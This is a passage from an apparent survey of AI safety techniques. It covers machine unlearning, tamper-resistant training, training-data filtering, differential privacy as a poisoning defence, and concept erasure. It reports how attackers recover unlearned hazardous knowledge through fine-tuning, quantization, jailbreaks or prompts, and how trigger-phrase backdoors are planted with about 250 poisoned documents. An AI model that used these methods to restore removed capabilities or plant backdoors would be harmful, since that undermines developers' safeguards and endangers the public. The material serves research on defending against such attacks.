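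A control experiment by Deeb and Roger supports their interpretation. They invented a set of birthdays and trained a model on some of them, without having taught it any beforehand. Its score on the others rose to at most 31.2 per cent, so the training taught it almost nothing about those. When they instead taught a model all the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. Benchmarks that use invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from the original training, although this comparison rests on a single dataset.

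The test can show that a method only hid knowledge, but it cannot prove that a method removed it. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it does not work for a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removal, since making knowledge very hard to reach could be enough. But researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard such knowledge is to reach.

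### Compression and facts in the prompt

Some people may bring knowledge back without meaning to. Users often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, commonly by storing each weight in 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so the compression software rounds each weight to the nearest one. If unlearning has moved a weight by much less than the gap between two values, the new weight will usually round to the same value as the original.

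In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured these changes in several unlearning methods and found them 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap. How much knowledge returns is less clear. They cite an earlier result of up to 83 per cent recovery, but for their own experiments they report gains of at most 5 percentage points in the abstract and 6 to 7 in the introduction. Most of the methods whose unlearning survived compression had changed the model too little to remove much knowledge.

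Their own method, MANSU, uses *circuit attribution*, which estimates how much each part of the network contributes to the model's answers on the dangerous subject. It changes only the parts that contribute most, and enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. On Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, compression then lowered the biology score by a further 4 points instead of raising it. The method assumes that attribution can find the parts of the network that hold the knowledge, and that the user compresses the model in the expected format. It guarantees that the changed weights will still differ from the originals after rounding, which does not by itself protect against fine-tuning. This guarantee is loose in practice, because the software estimates the gap only to within an order of magnitude.

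Users can supply the facts a model has unlearned, and no change to the weights can prevent this. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this *ununlearning* and argue that unlearning is therefore not enough to control what a model produces. Better removal methods would not solve the problem, because even a model perfectly retrained without those facts has the same weakness. The danger depends on what the attacker lacks, since someone who already has the facts may need only the model's reasoning, while someone without them has to find them elsewhere.

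### Defences against retraining

By 2026 researchers had developed various methods meant to survive fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences, old and new, at different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. They counted the steps an attacker needed to bring the biology score above 60 per cent, and stopped after about 500. None of the ten defences held at every learning rate. The table gives the average number of steps for RMU, for TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, and for a model without unlearning.

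| Model | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | Not reached | 40 | 23 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 |

An evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have judged TAR a success, because its score stayed near 31 per cent. Carlini and colleagues described a similar mistake with default settings in 2019.

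The ordinary Llama model also needed some training to pass 60 per cent. Part of the gain must therefore come from new learning or practice with the questions, so this test, unlike Deeb and Roger's, cannot separate hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. It measures how much training is needed to get the capability, which is what matters to an attacker who wants to use it. By that measure RMU gave very little protection, adding only 10 to 13 steps at the two higher rates.

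Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, stretches some of the model's weight matrices by a large factor and inserts layers that cancel the effect. The model gives the same answers as before, but ordinary training breaks it before it can learn anything. With a large enough factor, this worked at every learning rate they tried. They also proved a limit on this method and a broad class of similar ones. If M is the largest stretching factor in the network, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce that factor to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times larger. With k = 4, a factor of 10,000 falls to 10. SpecDef may discourage accidental or unskilled misuse, but it gives little security against an adaptive attacker. The analysis also leaves out attackers with the resources to train a new model from scratch.

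Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why fine-tuning restores knowledge so quickly. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mainly alters the activations along these directions, and training on almost any similar text pushes them back. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attacker reverses along direction k:

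recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If the activations vary a hundred times less along one direction than along another, the same recovery takes a hundred times as many steps. The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning, therefore takes the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss, so that it acts mainly on the minor ones.

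On Deeb and Roger's split test, the best combination of methods resisted fine-tuning much better than RMU. Fine-tuning raised the RMU model's cybersecurity score from 28.7 to 54.6 per cent, close to the original 57.6. With the combination, the score rose only from 25.9 to 31.6 per cent, and the biology score only from 22.8 to 26.4. The MMLU score fell by less than one point. Much of the improvement came from an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, which had already held the biology score to 29.7 per cent after fine-tuning. Adding Minor Component Unlearning to RMU alone lowered the biology score after fine-tuning only from 49.8 to 48.7 per cent.

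These results are encouraging against one kind of attacker. The theory assumes a limited training budget and uses a linear approximation of how the network learns. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and compression for future work, and Rosati and colleagues did not include Xiao's method in their comparison of learning rates. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which dates from November, still measures forgetting the older way, by accuracy on WMDP questions.

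*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* found that most published evaluations assume black-box access, and that no family of methods it reviewed achieves "true forgetting". The survey describes true forgetting as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but defines it as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, which is the standard for deleting records rather than removing capabilities.

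Unlearning also creates an opening for attackers who want to destroy knowledge instead of recovering it. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that accepts requests to remove named entities, such as people or brands, from its model. A model may represent unrelated entities in overlapping ways, so removing one can damage its knowledge of another. The attacker files valid requests to remove entities that overlap with the real target. With black-box access, the attacker can look for these overlaps in a similar open model. The company then checks that the requested entities are gone and may not notice the other damage. The paper's defence restores the damaged knowledge afterwards, but assumes the company can say in advance which entities need protection. The attack would not work against a developer that chose its own forget set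 and took no requests from outsiders.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. This in effect returns to the standard of a model trained without S, but S now includes everything that a filter identifies as belonging to the subject, not just the records that somebody asked to delete. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They reported that these models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, without losing unrelated abilities.

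Rosati and colleagues included one of these models, with the strictest filter, in their comparison. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model reached only 47.6 per cent on the biology questions after about 500 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60 per cent after 126 steps on average, roughly twice as many as TAR needed. Filtering gave the strongest resistance of the ten defences at that rate, but much less than the figure of 10,000 steps might suggest. The set-ups differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but the learning rate probably explains part of the gap.

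Before any fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 40.8 per cent, while the RMU model in the same comparison scored 25.9. A model that has not read the specialist material can still answer some questions from general biology or from clues in the wording. If the filtered model's score is typical of an ignorant model, a score near chance (25 per cent) suggests that the method has disrupted the model's answers rather than made it ignorant. The comparison is rough because the two models had different training and the filter may have missed some documents, but it suggests that researchers were wrong to treat a score near chance as the ideal.

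Filtering also has drawbacks. It has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, and Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to filter the data and retrain an existing model. A filter also needs a clean boundary between dangerous and useful material, which Barez and colleagues think does not exist. An attacker with the weights and suitable text can still teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

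### Open weights and company interfaces

The black-box assumption in the early tests was wrong for open models, because anyone who downloads one can use all of these attacks, at any learning rate and as many times as they like.

It holds better for a model that stays on a company's servers. Customers cannot edit its activations or remove its weights, and the company decides how to compress it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, but the company can inspect the data first. Li and colleagues suggested applying unlearning again after such fine-tuning, before the customer gets access to the fine-tuned model. A method that only hides knowledge may be useful here, because the attacker lacks the most effective tools for uncovering it.

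Attackers can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge through prompts alone. Deeb and Roger cite a study in which handwritten jailbreaks got past RMU, which had withstood many automated attacks. Łucki and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who recovered a moderate amount of knowledge by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into questions that look harmless on their own.

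A company can at least check who is asking. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, suggests finer divisions, with an identity check for moderately risky topics and a professional certificate for the most dangerous ones. He estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The proposal is untested. It would link people's identities to their questions, and could exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the right certificates. It also depends on the company running the model, since anyone who has the weights can avoid the check.

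## Differential privacy: a guarantee for one record, used against many

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of training data after training, while *differential privacy* limits that influence in advance. A model trained with a person's record turns out almost the same as one trained without it. The US Census, Google and Apple have used differential privacy to handle personal data. Researchers also proposed it as a defence against data poisoning, because it limits how much a single malicious record can change a model, but attackers can usually plant more than one.

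### The guarantee for one record

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. Let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The definition of unlearning by Neel and colleagues has the same form, and ε and δ play the same roles in both. Researchers call ε the privacy budget. Ignoring δ, one record can multiply a probability by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. If a model trained without a patient's file would reveal her diagnosis in 1 per cent of training runs, adding her file at ε = 1 can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent.

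This guarantee holds against a strong attacker. It covers someone who already knows all the other records, because it holds for every possible dataset, and someone with white-box access, because it applies to the weights themselves. Later changes to the model, including the fine-tuning and compression that reversed so much unlearning, cannot weaken it as long as nobody uses the record again.

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016 and which Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) set out step by step in *Crowding Out the Noise*. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, meaning the direction and size of the change in the weights that would reduce the error on that example, and then averages the gradients over a batch. DP-SGD first *clips* each gradient g to a maximum length C by replacing it with

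g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

Clipping shortens any example's gradient that is longer than C to length C, without changing its direction, and leaves shorter ones alone. The algorithm then adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to the sum of the clipped gradients. No example can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether any one example was included. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model. Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so software tracks the total.

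### From one record to a group

The definition also gives a limit for larger groups, called *group privacy*. A dataset can be turned into another that differs in k records by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). The allowance for rare exceptions also grows, from δ to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

The factor grows so quickly that the limit is useful only for small groups. Suppose ε = 1, δ = 0, and an attacker wants a result that has a 1 per cent chance without any poison.

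| Poisoned records | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No limit (the formula gives 148%) |

The guarantee helps very little when applied to the opposite result, that the attack fails. It implies only that an attack with five records must still fail in at least about 0.7 per cent of training runs.

### The case for a weak threat model

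In the 2017 blog post *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, Jeff Wu argued for using the guarantee against poisoning anyway. He admitted that an attacker who controls only a few inputs is a very weak threat model, and that assuming a weaker attacker to get a guarantee goes against usual security practice. His defence was that poisoning seemed harder than typical security problems, and that existing systems probably had almost no guarantees.

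Wu's argument depends on new inputs being hard for the attacker to add, which is plausible if the unit of protection is a user account. His example was a Netflix dataset with about 100 million ratings, 500,000 users and 20,000 films. The average film had 5,000 ratings, so an attacker with 1 per cent of the accounts could give a typical film as many ratings as all its honest users did. Differential privacy would not prevent that. It would help against a single user who gives bad ratings to every film except the one they want to promote.

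While kε is small, e^(kε) is close to 1 + kε, so the possible damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts and therefore to the attacker's costs. But Wu himself pointed out that the attacker chooses k, so nobody can assume that kε is small. He hoped other methods, such as watching for suspicious patterns in account creation, would catch large groups. He also thought that a closer analysis of particular algorithms might give better limits for groups than the general formula.

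Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the idea into a theorem. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, though not the random noise it will draw, and can change up to k records. A cost J measures how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. If this cost is never negative and δ = 0, then

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

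To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ records. Reducing the cost to a hundredth of its original value requires changing at least 5 records when ε = 1 and 47 when ε = 0.1. The result is weaker when δ is above zero, because the theorem then doesn't rule out an attacker reducing the cost to zero by changing enough records.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learning algorithm. The attacks worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but they did less damage than the theory allowed. Differential privacy seemed to protect better than it guarantees, and Ma and colleagues left the reason open.

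### 250 poisoned documents

The theorem's guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, whatever their share of the data, and recent evidence suggests that the number is the right measure. Earlier studies of language models had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The goal was a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

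The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

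A group of 250 records is far too large for the guarantee. For that group, ε would have to be about 0.016 to keep a 1 per cent chance from rising above 55 per cent. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on a language model that Google trained privately from scratch, gives an ε of at most 2. At ε = 2, the upper limit on that chance passes 100 per cent with only three records. Each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two records. Google's data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy would count separately, so a single poisoned document might be enough to make the guarantee useless.

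Souly and colleagues did not use private training, so their experiment does not show that 250 documents would defeat it. Other experiments suggest that private training can raise the number of documents an attacker needs.

### Protection that the guarantee does not explain

The early results were mixed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments by Hong and colleagues in which DP-SGD worked as a defence. They found that poisoned data tended to produce longer gradients that pointed in unusual directions. Clipping shortens these gradients, and noise makes their direction matter less. According to *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), one of the first tests of DP-SGD showed some protection against certain poisoning attacks but unpromising results against backdoors. The defence can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Witches'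 Brew* (2020), a study of poisoned image classifiers, pushing the attack's success below 15 per cent reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 per cent.

In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) doubted that privacy itself was responsible for the successes. Ma and colleagues had compared poisoned private models with clean private ones, but Oprea and Jagielski thought a defender choosing a training method should compare private models with ordinary ones. They trained simple classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 5s and attacked one test image at a time by adding five mislabelled copies of it to the training data. They scored a defence 0 if it undid the damage completely and 1 if it did no better than ordinary training. The median score for private training was 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the result worse.

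Part of this result comes from how they measured vulnerability. Their baseline was an ordinary model trained on clean data, so the score includes any error the privacy noise causes, even if the poison has no effect. Oprea and Jagielski reply that it does not matter to a defender whether poison or privacy caused a misclassification. This is reasonable if the attacker only wants one image misclassified. But a backdoor attacker wants a particular response to a trigger, and making the model less accurate does not necessarily produce it.

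Oprea and Jagielski also tried clipping without noise, which gives no differential privacy. Clipping alone beat ordinary training in 45 to 60 per cent of cases at three of the four clipping lengths they tested, while private training did worse than ordinary training throughout the range they reported. They concluded that earlier successes probably came from clipping.

A later experiment on a language model shows the gap between guarantee and practice more clearly. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) developed *AMULET*, a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others, and its 2026 version includes a test of DP-SGD against a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 67,349 examples to classify sentences as positive or negative. They poisoned some of the examples by inserting the string "cf" and changing the label to the attacker's target. The table shows how often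 the trigger then produced that label.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training did protect against the attack at 67 records. Waheed and colleagues repeated each configuration five times, and the attack went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. Private training reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1.

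The guarantee does not certify this protection, however. For 67 records at ε = 1, the group factor is e^67, or about 10^29, so the guarantee would still hold if the attack succeeded in practically every run. At ε = 8, the factor for just one record is almost 3,000, which is already too large to limit a result with a 1 per cent chance. The two settings gave nearly the same results, although ε = 8 should have done far worse if the formal guarantee explained the protection.

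Waheed and colleagues give a more likely explanation, based on how the training works. Clipping and noise can suppress a pattern that appears in only 67 examples, whereas 3,367 examples produce a steady push in one direction that survives both. Waheed and colleagues also write that the results follow the group-privacy bound, which they say certifies protection for small numbers of poisoned records. Protection does fade as the group grows, as the bound predicts. But at ε = 1 the bound guarantees almost nothing for more than a handful of records, and the measured protection extended to much larger groups.

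Without a certificate, the result holds only for the attack tested, which was a standard one not adapted to private training. An adaptive attacker could plant more records, or design examples whose gradients are short enough to escape clipping but all point the same way. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) had already developed poisoning attacks that take clipping into account, although their purpose was to measure how much privacy DP-SGD gives in practice. ONION, a defence built for text backdoors, did better against the larger attacks. It deletes words to which a language model assigns low probability, and it kept the attack's success rate at around 8 per cent regardless of the number of poisoned records. It would probably do worse against a trigger that looked like ordinary text.

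### Certificates for larger groups

Wu's hope for better limits on groups has partly come true. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who can add or remove up to R training examples and then slightly alter the test image. The defence trains many models privately, adds noise to the test image and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no attacker within the stated limits can change it.

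The calculation derives a stronger guarantee from private training than the general formula does. A private algorithm satisfies the definition for many pairs (ε, δ), so a single pair describes it only crudely. The method uses the whole curve, which gives the smallest possible δ for each ε. It also calculates the effect of each mixture of additions and removals separately instead of applying the one-record guarantee R times. Groups are easy to get wrong even in this specialised work. The paper points out that an earlier certificate, by Liu and colleagues, did not account for how the attacker's influence on training grows with R.

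These certificates are still far from practical for language models. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10, the defence needs many trained models, and the guarantees can reduce accuracy. Deep Partition Aggregation, an alternative in the same paper, also needs many models. It divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. One poisoned record can affect only one part, so R records can corrupt at most R votes. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents could not change the result, a developer would need more than 500 models, even if all the unaffected models gave the same answer. The joint certificate also assumes that the attacker changes the test input only slightly. That assumption comes from research on image classifiers and does not suit a trigger phrase in a chatbot prompt.

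### Knowledge that many documents share

Differential privacy has a different problem with dangerous knowledge, because it is meant to hide what is particular to one record while keeping what many records share. A differentially private study of medical files, for example, should still find that smoking causes cancer.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain what this means for a language model in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw the sequence. If many sequences contain information about the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it. This result suits privacy but not capability removal, because a dangerous technique described in 1,000 documents is the kind of shared information that private training is designed to keep.

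Private training does reduce a model's knowledge. *VaultGemma* reports a score of 11.2 per cent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size without private training. The noise may also have removed some rare dangerous details, but no more readily than harmless ones.

A model trained with differential privacy can still memorise passages that are repeated in its training data. The technical report describes a test on about a million samples of the training data, in which the model was given 50 tokens and checked for whether it continued with the next 50. The test detected no memorised text. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. The model reproduced 7.6 per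 cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with the same training data. Diwan and colleagues could not inspect Google's data, so they do not know how often it contained each passage. Their result is compatible with the guarantee, which at ε = 2 allows five copies together to multiply the probability of an output by about 22,000.

A larger unit of protection can solve this problem for people. Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect each user's whole contribution where the data can be matched to users. For a dangerous subject, the equivalent would be to treat every document about it as one record. The developer would then need a list of all those documents, and could use that list to leave them out of the training data instead.

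### The people behind preference data

Differential privacy transfers well to AI safety when the aim is still to protect the people in a dataset. To make chatbots behave as intended, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that scores new answers. These comparisons can reveal a person's values and cultural background. An attacker may want to find out whether a particular person's comparison was in the data. This attack fits the original threat model because it targets one record.

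The guarantee holds even if someone has poisoned the rest of the dataset, as *Truth Serum* (2022) points out, but its strength depends on the privacy budget. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues found that private training stopped a poisoned model from printing a secret in its training data. However, at budgets that kept the model usable, an attacker could still recover the secret by probing the model's losses.

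*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) presents two methods for protecting preference data in best-of-N sampling, a common technique in which a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. An attacker could send prompts related to a particular comparison and watch which answers come back. One of the methods adds random noise to each score before the system chooses. The noise has scale 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score.

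The noise also reduces *reward hacking*, in which the system picks an answer that scores well only because the reward model has overrated it. The more answers the system considers, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. Jain and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that above some value of ε the noise needed for privacy is no greater than the amount that is best for answer quality. This value is about 0.8 in their example, but it depends on a quantity that developers do not know in practice, so Jain and colleagues designed a second method that does not rely on it. The benefit for alignment comes from following the scores less strictly when choosing an answer, and earlier researchers had studied an equivalent method without using it for privacy.

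With this kind of noise, each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, which is a problem for a service that handles millions of queries. In *PSA*, Goel, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by adding noise only once. They compare a model's activations on good and bad answers, clip each difference, average the differences and add noise to the average. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations steers its behaviour, and the model can then answer any number of queries with no further loss of privacy. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to accept correction, and found little loss in performance. The guarantee covers one demonstration, so a person who supplied many would have weaker protection.

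Differential privacy is still rarely used in alignment proper. Goel, Hu and colleagues describe their study as the first on aligning language models with private datasets. Jain and colleagues say that others have applied differential privacy widely to alignment during training, but cite only two papers. In both of these studies, the adversary is someone trying to learn about the data. The definition of differential privacy places no condition on how a model should behave, so a misaligned model can satisfy it.

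Preference data may also suit Wu's original idea better than web text does. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they add that its feasibility is less well studied. A developer can check who its contractors are, so each extra identity takes an attacker some effort. If the guarantee covered everything that one contractor supplied, a lone saboteur could do little, but at ε = 1 five working together could exceed the limit. The same limit would apply to honest contractors with unusual views. Similarly, Solanki and colleagues found that private training made it harder for groups to influence a company's model by changing their own data, as when job applicants all add the same tag to their CVs so that an automated system will credit them with a skill.

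## Concept erasure: a bias-removal method and the reader it guards against

*Concept erasure* targets the kind of shared information that differential privacy preserves. It changes a model's internal representations so that a chosen class of predictors cannot recover from them an attribute found across the whole dataset, such as gender. In the threat model, the predictor, or reader, has the role of the attacker.

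### Gender in word vectors

One of the best-known early attempts to remove bias in this way dealt with *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning, so the step from "man" to "king" is about the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic on an embedding trained on Google News produced the analogy in their title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They worried that a search engine using such an embedding could rank John's page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the names.

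To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and found the single direction that best explained the differences. They then removed the component along this direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Before the change, 19 per cent of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies were stereotypes according to most of the crowd workers who rated them. Afterwards, 6 per cent were. They also described *indirect bias*, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", but for this they could report only promising examples.

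Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the rest of the vector. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and used an algorithm without gender labels to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the gender of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that debiasing had mostly hidden the bias, and that a program for sorting CVs could still learn to favour men from what was left.

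### Linear guardedness

One response was to learn from the data which directions to remove. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative null-space projection*, or INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the part of each vector that the classifier used, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent.

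Ravfogel and colleagues also reran Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The type of non-linear classifier used in 2019 now did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Repeating only the earlier attack would have made the problem look solved. Ravfogel and colleagues report the failure and warn that the attributes "are not protected under non-linear classifiers".

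Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gave the goal an exact definition. Let X be the representation and Z the attribute. A linear reader predicts Z from a score of the form b + WX, which is a constant plus weighted sums of the coordinates of X. X *linearly guards* Z if no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which ignores X altogether. This must hold for every convex loss function, a class that includes the usual ones for training classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that the condition holds exactly when

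E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every value z

The condition is that the average representation must be the same for every value of the attribute. LEACE rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and then reverses the rescaling. This changes the representations less than any other linear edit that meets the condition.

The guarantee concerns averages, so it protects a population only as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noted that a classifier can still recover gender among the nurses in a set of biographies that is guarded for gender overall. The averages are also estimated from a sample, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for that sample but not automatically for new data.

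Linear guardedness does not ensure fair decisions either. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of biographies from BERT, an early language model, and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

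### What a linear reader misses

An example shows how much information can survive. Suppose X has two coordinates, the four points below are equally common, and the attribute is the sign of the coordinates' product.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ · x₂ | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | + |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | + |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | − |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | − |

The two "+" points average to (0, 0), and so do the two "−" points. A linear reader computes b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its average score is b in both groups, whatever the weights. Under a convex loss, scores that vary around b have an average loss at least as high as the constant score b, so the linear reader does no better with X than without it. But a reader that multiplies the coordinates identifies the attribute every time. LEACE would leave these points unchanged because the group averages already match.

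Whether these four points satisfy the definition depends on the loss. A straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly, so a linear classifier scored by accuracy beats guessing. The points satisfy the definition in *LEACE* but not the earlier one in *Null It Out*, which uses accuracy.

Information can escape even through a linear layer. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows this with a similar arrangement of four clusters and a classifier with four labels, one for each quadrant. The classifier computes a linear score for each label and picks the highest, which is not a linear operation. The chosen label reveals the quadrant, and therefore the attribute. Earlier papers, including *Null It Out*, had assumed that a final linear layer could not recover what a linear eraser had removed.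 That assumption is safer for yes-or-no decisions. The 2022 paper proves that such a decision cannot reveal a two-valued attribute if the eraser has defeated linear classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. The proof does not cover a language model's choice of each token from many thousands.

### When the reader is the rest of the model

A company that uses a classifier for hiring or lending can choose what reads the edited vectors. In *Null It Out*, the eraser sits just before the network's last layer, so only that linear layer receives them. Safety researchers often edit activations in the middle of a large language model, where many later non-linear layers can combine coordinates in the way the product reader does. If training continues after the edit, the model may also learn new ways to represent the attribute. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training would lead a model to encode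 the attribute non-linearly and so defeat the eraser.

A 2026 experiment comes close to testing this. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any such fine-tuning. The method resembles the 2016 search for a gender direction. Nadaf ran the same text through the model after each of two instructions, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave the main directions in which they differed.

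Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the share at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf instead fine-tuned the model normally and removed the directions only while it was writing its answers, 64 per cent of the misalignment remained.

Editing the weights worked even less well. Nadaf edited them to block the directions, then measured how hard one had to push the activations along those directions to bring the misalignment back. The edited model needed no harder a push than the unedited one. A new search found about 97 per cent of the reckless-versus-cautious signal inside the space the edit should have cleared. This search is much like Gonen and Goldberg's test, because it looks for the attribute again after the edit instead of checking only the measure the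 edit was built to improve.

The zero is impressive because all the later layers could have read whatever was left. But the model also completely lost the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the edit may have stopped it from representing a bad adviser at all. The random directions are a weak control, because they probably carried less of the model's activity. The result comes from one model, and a small change of method can reverse it. In an experiment that Nadaf cites, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a smaller model while pushing its activations away from a similar direction, instead of deleting the component. This raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the push.

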